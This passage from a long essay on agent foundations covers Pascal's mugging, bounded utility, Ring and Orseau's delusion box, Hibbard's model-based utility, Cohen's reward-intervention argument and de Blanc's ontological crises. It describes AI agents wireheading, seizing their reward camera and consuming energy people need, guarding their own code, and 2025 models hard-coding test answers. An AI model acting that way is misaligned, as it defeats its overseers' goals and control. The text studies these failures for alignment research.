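Gaining power can also lead an unbounded maximiser to choose plans that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose that each increase in power gives an agent a new plan, and that the kth plan is worth 3ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ and nothing otherwise. The expected utility of the newest plan is 1.5ᵏ, so the agent always prefers it. The tenth plan has an expected utility of 57.7 and a 99.9 per cent chance of yielding nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser so as to exclude this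 behaviour. Under its definition, an agent with growing power must make high-value outcomes more and more certain as well as raise the expected value. The two requirements are equivalent if value is bounded.

### What the proposed remedies cost

All the main remedies can make the agent's estimate of the gamble settle, but the result often depends on a number that the designers have to choose:

| Change to the agent | Where its estimate settles | Choice |
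|---|---|---|
| Limits payoffs to between −10 and 10 | −0.08 | Refuse |
| Limits payoffs to between −100 and 100 | 0.35 | Accept |
| Discounts by 0.9 a step, with payoff n arriving at step n | Nowhere | Keeps reversing |
| Discounts by 0.5 a step, with payoff n arriving at step n | −0.43 | Refuse |
| Ignores hypotheses with a probability below 2% | −5.16 | Refuse |
| Ignores hypotheses with a probability below 1% | 6.23 | Accept |
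| Divides each probability by the size of the payoff, and gives the rest to a payoff of 0 | −0.33 | Refuse |

**Bounded utility** guarantees a finite answer, because hypotheses the agent has not yet considered can change its estimate by no more than their total probability times the largest possible payoff. The designers have to choose the limit, and the agent cannot learn from observation whether 10 or 100 was right. An agent whose utility is near the upper limit has almost no reason to make things better, and one near the lower limit has almost no reason to stop them getting worse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of a lower limit, since each further year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the last.

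Bounds on utility also matter for predictions about self-improving systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that if the programs' fitness converges, so does their expected utility, provided that the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. Without a bound, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could send expected utility towards minus infinity.

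**Discounting** future utility protects Pascal from some muggers' offers. If he discounted by 0.9 a day, an endless series of happy days would be worth only ten happy days to him, and he would keep his wallet. But the mugger could instead offer a single enormous benefit tomorrow. Discounting would multiply its value by 0.9 just once, so the mugger could make up for it by offering a ninth more. Discounting limits total utility only if something else limits the utility of each step, as in AIXI, whose rewards are bounded.

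The agent may still need some discounting to have a best policy. If acting at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never acting is worth 0, the agent can always do better by acting one step later, so no policy is best, even though utility never exceeds 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar case and therefore requires a continuous utility function when it extends AIXI beyond rewards. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future must make very little difference to total utility.

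Beckstead and Thomas quote a 1714 letter in which Nicolaus Bernoulli recommends treating very small probabilities as zero. They object that which possibilities get ignored depends on how finely the agent describes them. A one in two chance of ten happy years seems well above any threshold, but if the agent lists every way those years could go, each one has a probability below the threshold. Their improved version ignores the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. It still needs a threshold, and *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), which defends a similar approach, acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains.

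A threshold is particularly risky for an agent that modifies itself often. If the risk from each rewrite falls below the threshold, the agent ignores them all, even though the risks add up, as they do for successors approved on test results. The agent could avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole series of rewrites, if it knew in advance how long the series would be.

**A prior that penalises large claims** makes the probability fall as the payoff grows. Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, but calls this a hack. An agent with that prior might conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to simulate. The encyclopaedia entry *Pascal's mugging* credits Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty", which makes a hypothesis less probable the more influence it gives the agent. Yudkowsky objected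 that this could penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention.

Some agents have great influence. If an agent controls a dam above a city of a million people, a penalty proportional to the number of people affected makes it start out a million times too sceptical about what its gates can do. Self-improvement could make this error worse, because an agent that gained influence would be slow to believe it had. The penalty also does not by itself avoid the conclusion of de Blanc's theorem. In the environments used in his proof, the payoff does not depend on the agent's actions, so there is no influence to penalise.

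### Whether an agent should take such gambles

The remedies so far rest on the assumption that Pascal should keep his wallet. Beckstead and Thomas show that this assumption is harder to defend than it looks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks worth making, because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer, and dies that night.

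Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for evaluating such prospects must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, any sure thing is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must give up transitivity, so each exchange in a series can be an improvement although the last prospect is worse than the first. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

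To show a problem with timidity, they start with a plan that has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this may be at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose a change to the plan saves 10,000 lives instead, except in one per cent of the cases where it would have worked, when it saves 999. That looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and saves one fewer life in the same exceptional cases. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. If each change is an improvement, the final plan is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

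Timid theories also make choices depend on events the agent cannot affect. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of good lives in the universe, up to a limit of one million. It can add 100 lives for certain or take an even chance of adding 1,000. In an otherwise empty universe it takes the gamble, which is worth 500 lives in expectation. If 999,900 people already have good lives in a distant galaxy, only 100 more lives count, so the gamble is worth 50 and the agent chooses the certain 100. The agent therefore needs an accurate count of the people in that galaxy, even though it will never reach them.

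*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that agents should accept recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. He distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to one of two results, both of which he finds more absurd than fanaticism itself. Suppose that at some tiny probability, no prize, however large, beats a sure gain of 100 lives. If a large enough prize at that probability can beat a sure gain of one life, then multiplying the number of lives at stake in both options by 100 changes which option is better, although every life is worth as much as any other. If no prize at that probability can beat any sure gain, then there must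 be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism must often reject a ranking of options that they already know they would accept if they learned more. For a self-improving agent, this could mean disagreeing with a better-informed successor.

Other philosophers are unconvinced. Wilkinson discusses Bradley Monton's argument that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and that a person has one short life in which to make such gambles. Wilkinson replies that countless agents together determine how well the world goes, so the repetitions need not all belong to one person. This reply works only if the gambles are largely independent, but many copies of one AI system acting on the same false hypothesis would all lose together. In *On the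 Offense against Fanaticism*, Cross and colleagues describe Bottomley and Williamson (2024) as a direct rebuttal of Wilkinson. The argument about scale seems open to challenge, because someone might reasonably take a risk with ten lives that they would refuse with ten million.

Even if Wilkinson is right, designers cannot learn from his argument how to build a fanatical agent. He compares simple gambles, each with one possible prize. An agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility has to add up infinitely many prizes, and under de Blanc's conditions the total does not exist.

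Beckstead and Thomas argue that any confidence in a reckless theory makes an agent reckless if it handles its uncertainty between theories by maximising expected utility. If they are right, designers who are unsure whether to bound such an agent's utility function can't prevent recklessness by dividing its confidence between a bounded function and a reckless unbounded one. Suppose Pascal gives 99 per cent of the weight to a utility function that never exceeds 100 and one per cent to his original one. The mugger can restore the original expected gain of about 99 days by promising 100 times as much.

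## A device that lets the agent choose what it observes

Bounding an agent's utility at 1 protects it from muggers, but the agent may still reach 1 in a way its designers did not intend. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which soon learned to drive in circles. They then consider an agent that can set its own observations using a mechanism they call a delusion box.

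The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. If the world sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent writes as part of each action. The other part of the action affects the world as usual. At first d passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that always shows a reward of 1. A delivery robot with such a box could stay in the depot and watch a film of parcels arriving on time. The box stands for anything an agent might do to its own inputs, such as covering a camera or reprogramming the hardware that pays out its reward. Researchers often call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

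An agent can use the box without changing its utility function, so the theorem that the realistic chess program would not rewrite its own does not rule this out. Ring and Orseau note that being a Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using it either. The encyclopaedia entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### Four agents with access to the box

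Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but have different utility functions and weight future steps differently.

The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards, each between 0 and 1, over a fixed number of future steps. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries to set its reward to 1, it earns at least P per step on average, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't try, it earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. So it starts using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is 0.71 if r̄ is 0.6, and 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9. A higher r̄ only delays the switch, because an agent that explores a world with a box can become almost certain that the box exists.

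The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose doing the real task would take ten steps, while the box could display the right observations in three. Doing the task is then worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻³, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. This threshold falls if the real task is harder and takes more steps, so the agent then needs less evidence of a box to choose it.

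The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. Each wrong prediction eliminates hypotheses that hold about half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly log₂(1/p) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability p. Suppose all worlds with a box have a combined prior probability of one in 1,000, and the true world has a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The agent will make about 10 errors before it concludes that it has a box, but about 500 before it learns how the world works. It will find the box first and then use it to show itself something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

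The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some future step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently, because it can learn nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it wrote itself. Their argument covers only a version that already knows the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as arguments, not full proofs.

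They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But this agent values only information, so it would deliver parcels only if doing so gave it information. It could also value watching coin tosses as much as studying physics, because each toss of a fair coin rules out half of the remaining hypotheses about the sequence.

### When the world can damage the agent

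Ring and Orseau show why an agent that only watches its box might not be harmless. They let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. A reward-seeking agent receives 1 at each step while its code is intact and 0 afterwards, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

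This agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it can still see threats coming. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it has to replace everything it sees. It must look at the world to protect itself, but looking leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent faces a similar conflict and might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the device.

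The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to stay intact, because it would learn nothing as a simpleton. But survival alone does not satisfy it, so it keeps investigating the world, though more cautiously.

### Scoring the world instead of the screen

The first three agents use the box because their utility depends only on what they observe or predict they will observe. Hibbard proposes that the agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the states in that model. Given a history h, it picks the model q that best combines a good fit to the history with a short description. The model has hidden states, which the agent cannot see directly, and many sequences z of hidden states may be consistent with the history. The agent averages over them:

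u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all z,

where u_q is a utility function defined on the model's states as well as on the history.

One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to betting on whether a lamp will be on or off. Every four steps, a coin toss sets the lamp's state, which stays the same until the next toss. The agent sees the lamp on a screen and bets on its state at the next step, getting 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it switch the screen to a picture it chooses.

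With the true picture on the screen, the agent can predict the lamp correctly for three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it always shows its own picture, it no longer knows the lamp's state and wins only half of its bets. Now compare Hibbard's agent with one that checks its bets against the screen:

| What the agent scores | Utility per step with the true picture | Utility per step with its own picture | Choice |
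|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | 0.875 | 1 | Uses the box |
| The lamp, as its model describes it | 0.875 | 0.5 | Leaves the box alone |

The agent that scores the screen can always make the picture match its bet. Hibbard's agent could do the same, but its model predicts that changing the picture would not change the lamp.

Hibbard's agent avoids delusion only because it needs information. It has to see the lamp only once after each coin toss, so it could use the box to show itself anything on the other three steps and still average 0.875. If the lamp followed a fixed pattern instead of a coin toss, the agent could stop looking once it had learned the pattern. Hibbard acknowledges that continued observation has no extra value in a deterministic world.

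### What the designer has to describe in advance

Designers have to write Hibbard's utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they describe the variable it depends on, and the agent later matches that description to a variable in its model. In the lamp example, the description is "the environment variable that is observed". Hibbard's other example uses a variable that the agent never observes, and the description identifies it only because the learned model contains exactly one such variable.

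The agent also needs a goal before it has a model of its environment. Hibbard gives it a training utility function that motivates it to learn, then later switches it to the intended one. The designers must either choose when to switch or have the agent decide based on how well it predicts. Hibbard says that designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define a model-based utility function.

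Even a correct description does not help if the agent's model is wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting yourself while trying to dry your hair. He regards this as a more basic failure than wireheading, since an agent with such a poor model would fail at most things. More capable agents should fail this way less often.

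Greater capability does not obviously help an agent when a description fits two things. Suppose the utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the designers identify him by photographs. A detailed model of the world will contain both the man and many images of him. If the description matches the images, the agent may take better care of them than of him. With a good model, the agent can distinguish the man from the images without knowing which the designers meant.

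An agent whose utility function is based on what people value might also change the people to make them easier to please. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. An agent that evaluated next year's world by this year's values would gain nothing from changing people in this way. The designers would then have to decide whose values count, from which year, and what should happen when people change their minds for good reasons.

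### What an agent can learn from its rewards

Designers who cannot describe what they want might reward the agent for good results and leave it to work out what the rewards are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the agent cannot settle this from the rewards. If a large reward follows whenever people are satisfied, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied because the reward was sent. Cohen et al. show that no observation can refute that conclusion.

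Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an example in an article republished by The Decoder. A magic device displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. The agent can hypothesize that its reward equals the number on the display, or that it equals the number the camera records. As long as the camera points at the display, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so Bayes's rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, as it did for the agent that never opened its door.

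But this agent can easily test the display hypothesis by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward it records must match the paper, because it records its reward through the camera, and this match refutes the hypothesis. Even if the agent started out 99 per cent sure that the display was what mattered, one test would be enough to overturn that belief.

Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step and control of the camera would earn 1. The test takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward, and if the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can take control immediately afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, honest work is worth 6 and control is worth 10. If p is the probability of the camera hypothesis, testing is worth 0.9 × (6 + 4p), which is more than 6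 if p is above about 0.17. With γ at 0.99, the agent tests if p is above about 0.015. With γ at 0.5, it never tests, because the reward it would lose by testing is greater than the most it could gain.

Once it has made the test, the agent tries to ensure that the camera sees a 1 for ever. Cohen and Hutter argue that it could always use more energy to protect the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and that this would eventually leave people without enough energy to survive. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the six assumptions behind this conclusion and discusses how each might fail:

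| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | An agent that earns high rewards without asking where they come from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally | A deliberately pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to imitating people |
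| It has no large prior bias against the camera hypothesis | A program that has seen only chessboards |
| It can test the two hypotheses, at a cost that is small according to both | An agent that plans only a short way ahead or has stopped learning |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | A short-sighted agent sealed in a room with its operator |
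| It can beat a weaker agent at any game it is possible to win | Cohen thinks failure very unlikely |

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to seize the camera. The last two imply that it could do so and that people could not stop it. A designer worried only about a useless agent should therefore focus on the first four, and the fourth seems the easiest to deliberately violate. The resulting agent could not make long-term plans, a limitation Cohen expects many developers to reject.

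The third assumption is less secure than the example suggests. Cohen accepts that, for a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than the hypothesis that it comes from a memory cell in a computer. But he expects agents that do useful work in the real world to have detailed models of it, in which the memory cell is no longer a strange idea. The error therefore grows with capability, since a better model makes it easier for the agent to form the hypothesis that causes the error.

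Hibbard's agent avoids part of this problem because it does not learn its goal from rewards. Its designers tell it to care about the lamp, so a test with a piece of paper would teach it only that the screen can be wrong. But they still have to describe the lamp in a way that excludes the picture, and Cohen and colleagues say rewards cannot convey that distinction.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

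The argument so far concerns agents that plan to maximise reward, but training a neural network with rewards may not produce such an agent. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts two views. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that reward becomes a system's target only under conditions too narrow to matter for future systems. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

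Turner's objection starts from the idea that reward in training changes the network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations leading to each press are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns about the button, it uses its existing goals to judge whether to press it. It may predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, and refuse for the same reason that the realistic chess program left its utility function alone.

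Turner directs this objection mainly at policy-gradient training, a common family of methods. He accepts that AIXI would seek reward, since Hutter defined it to do so. The objection also depends on the robot not pressing the button by accident early on. If it did, training would directly strengthen button-pressing.

Cohen answers this kind of objection in his essay with a thought experiment. A system plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what raises the score and do that, which amounts to deliberately pursuing reward. Cohen argues that once the system had learned that this works, it would try the same approach elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people, most of whom do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. People have innate drives as well as learned ones, so they are poor evidence about a system that has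 only its training.

Cohen's example shows that a broadly capable system must be able to treat a score as its goal, but not that the system will still want a high score when the game is over. A chess player can likewise try to win a game without caring about winning afterwards. If training rewards a system only when it completes the task, a system that wants to complete tasks and one that wants reward can do equally well, so we have no reason to expect training to favour the second. Turner's account has a similar gap, because it doesn't establish that training will produce the first rather than the second.

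Language models make the question harder because they learn about reward from text before anyone uses reward to train them. Thoughts about reward may therefore already be present when that training begins, and it can strengthen them. Turner has since accepted that this weakens part of his case, but he still expects that ordinary training will not make a system pursue reward above all else.

Evidence from recent models is inconclusive. Models in 2025 often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into the code instead of solving the problem. This could be reward-seeking, but a model whose only goal was to pass the tests would do the same. Changing the recorded score while the tests still failed would be closer to using a delusion box. When Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks meant to lead it by stages towards editing its own reward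 function, it edited the function in far fewer than one per cent of about 33,000 trials. That fits Turner's view, though a low rate in one experiment is weak evidence about more capable systems.

A more direct test would separate the two goals, as the piece of paper separates the display from the camera. Researchers could repeatedly let a model choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. Turner would count it against his prediction if a model chose the reward in more than 70 per cent of cases across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told or specifically trained to do so.

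## A corridor that is longer than the agent's model says

Hibbard's agent leaves its delusion box alone because its utility depends on the lamp, and its world model contains a lamp. Suppose the agent later finds a model that predicts better but has no variable for the lamp. It can no longer evaluate its utility function, so it cannot compare plans until it has a new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

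People can have such crises too. The LessWrong forum's encyclopaedia gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their goals no longer make sense.

In an ontological crisis, the agent's improvement causes the error, and the utility function may have been exactly right for the old model. Designers could prevent the crisis by fixing the agent's ontology, the set of states or objects in which its model describes the world, but de Blanc points out that this would make the agent weak. They could also define utility over observations, as in AIXI, since the possible sequences stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

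### From four squares to five

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function. He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and its action and the model's current state determine the probabilities of the next state. That new state then determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. A transition matrix T for each action and a single observation matrix A describe the model completely.

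In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The translation uses a map φ, which gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old one. The utility of a new state s is the average

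U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r), summed over all old states r.

A second map goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He chooses the two maps so that each model simulates the other as well as possible. For example, to predict a move in the five-square model, the agent translates its position into the four-square model, makes the move there and translates the result back. The answer should match the five-square model's direct prediction. After translation, the two models should also agree on what the agent will see.

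De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Esponda and Pouzo also use to measure how well a hypothesis fits. In the corridor, each model is certain where a move leads, so the divergence for that move is simply ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the translated prediction gives to the right square. It is 0 if q is 1, about 0.7 if q is a half, 4.6 if q is one per cent, and infinite if q is 0. The best pair of maps has the lowest total of

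Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the divergences for all starting states and each Σ runs over the actions. The two observation terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula do not match.

No pair of maps can be perfect. The middle square of the longer corridor is two steps from either end, and no square in the shorter one is. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small change could improve, and the best from ten runs gives these translations:

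| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal is "right end" | Utility if the goal is "third square" | Utility if each square to the right is worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.495 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 | 3 |

From the fourth square, the agent can simulate a move to the right perfectly. It translates its position as the old third square, moves right to the old fourth and translates that as the new fifth. A move to the left should lead to the middle square, but the translated prediction gives that square a probability of only 0.27 and the second square 0.715. From the middle square, a move to the right should lead to the fourth square, but the translated prediction gives that square a probability of only 0.36, so the divergence is ln(1/0.36),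 or about 1.02. The rest of the probability is split between the fifth square, at 0.50, and staying put, at 0.14.

### The reading that the method chooses

De Blanc tests only the goal "stand at the right end", which carries over intact to the longer corridor. The goal "stand on the third square" becomes ambiguous. In the old corridor, the third square is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the utility function does not record which description mattered. The method gives a utility of 1 to the square one step from the right end and 0.496 to the square two steps from the left end.

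Suppose the designers chose the third square because it has a charging socket, two steps from the left wall. In the longer corridor, the socket is still on the third square. An agent that has to finish on a single square will choose the fourth, miss the socket and record a utility of 1. Its calculation doesn't show that the goal had two readings. The method selects the reading that leads to the fourth square because squares next to a wall behave alike in both corridors, which is unrelated to the designers' reason for choosing the third.

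The last column of the table shows that translation also changes how the agent treats risk. In the old corridor, the agent was indifferent between standing on the second square and an even chance of the first or the third. After translation, the second square is still worth 1 but the gamble is worth only 0.75, so the agent now prefers the certainty of the second square.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. One published probability that seems to contradict this is an error in the paper, not a fault in the method. The paper gives a probability of 0.137 that the old third square comes back as the old first, at the other end of the corridor, but multiplying his two maps gives 0.001, and the printed probabilities in that column add up to 1.136.

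The claim is weaker in the other direction. When the new middle square is translated into the old model and back, it returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours. Its translated utility is always about halfway between those of its neighbours, so no goal defined over the four old squares can translate into a goal of standing on the middle square alone.

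De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it applies only to certain ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models whose time steps differ in length, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thinks the choice of ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is premature. Another asks why de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different result if the two distributions are swapped. In the corridor, only the order he uses works. In the reverse order, the divergence is infinite whenever the translated prediction gives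 any probability to a square that has zero probability under the other model. This happens somewhere for every pair of maps, so every pair would score infinity.

### An agent that keeps its first ontology

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in an online discussion that some agents never have an ontological crisis. If the designers write the agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology, the agent cannot abandon that ontology, because all its hypotheses use it. New evidence will either confuse the agent more and more or lead it to explain what it sees in the old terms. The utility function still applies without translation, though it may no longer refer to what the designers intended.

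Suppose all the agent's hypotheses describe a corridor of four squares, but some add a sticky patch that delays the agent by one move. The agent finds that crossing the corridor takes four moves instead of three. A patch on either the second or the third square would explain this. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever see, so Bayes's rule cannot change their relative probabilities.

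Starting from the left end, the agent reaches the third square only after three moves if the patch is on the second square. If the patch is on the third square, the agent arrives there after two moves and is still there after three. An agent that gives the two hypotheses equal probability and wants to be on the third square therefore assigns a utility of 0.5 to its position after two moves and 1 to its position after three. De Blanc's translation gives 0.496 and 1. An agent that keeps the old ontology must still choose between readings, and that choice now depends on its prior.

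Christiano also thinks it unlikely that designers will write a prior and a utility function by hand in one ontology. For practical use, De Blanc suggests roughly that designers give the agent probabilities over many ontologies, write the utility function for one that they understand, and have it translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. They could inspect the translations in advance, at least for ontologies they had thought to include.

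### Diamonds in a universe without basic atoms

An explanation such as sticky patches does little harm in a corridor, but the same kind of explanation could do much more harm in an agent whose goal concerns the whole physical world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes the problem of writing a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* measures the amount of diamond as the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has.

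This definition does not help AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what it will observe, and the designers can interpret only the predictions. A successful program may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

Arbital therefore considers an agent that people might have built before they knew of nuclear physics, whose hypotheses all describe universes of classical atoms. The model represents every atom as a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms that are bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms, and it can do so in any universe the agent considers.

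Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. No universe of classical atoms produces these results directly. The simplest such universe that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent now tries to make diamonds in the universe outside this imagined computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would then do in our universe. Diamonds made of protons, neutrons and electrons have no value to it, because its utility function counts only basic carbon.

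A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Even a successful rebinding involves a decision about values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a utility function written before anyone knew of neutrons doesn't determine whether it counts as carbon. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14, but only because its author already knew about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter, once we know that they have some but not all of the mental abilities that make up a person.

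Arbital considers several remedies:

- **Readable hypotheses.** Designers could restrict the agent to causal models, in which a program can search for a pattern, such as things that each bind to four others of the same kind. The program could search again after every change of model.
- **Labelled examples.** The agent could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The description might fit several things, as with the photographs of John Smith.
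- **Asking the programmers.** The agent could ask whenever several things match. But it also has to find the programmers in its new model, and it may have learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms.

Such a crisis is more likely to come from a change in how the agent represents the world than from new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about matter.

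A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the example makes the problem look harder than it is. The agent can relearn what a programmer is under a new theory through the same process that first taught it, and its beliefs about what the word refers to will probably adjust along with its physics. The commenter adds that because diamond is simple to define, people are tempted to write the goal directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would fail for more complicated goals. The objection seems right about systems that learn their concepts from examples or language, but it assumes that the learning process picked out the intended thing to begin with.

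### What a person's values refer to

De Blanc's agent has to translate its own utility function into its new model, while an AI that helps people has to translate theirs. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, where he represents a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. The person's utility depends mostly on latent variables, which the person infers using the model rather than observes directly. People care about trees and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the actual values of these variables, so someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

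An AI cannot simply use the person's model, which may predict badly, or its own, which may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to specify which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

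Asking people to judge outcomes does not solve the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if news reports show mass graves, but does not notice killings that the news never reports. The AI may then learn to keep killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead requires them to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval person's. Observing people's behaviour doesn't reveal everything they value, because they may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

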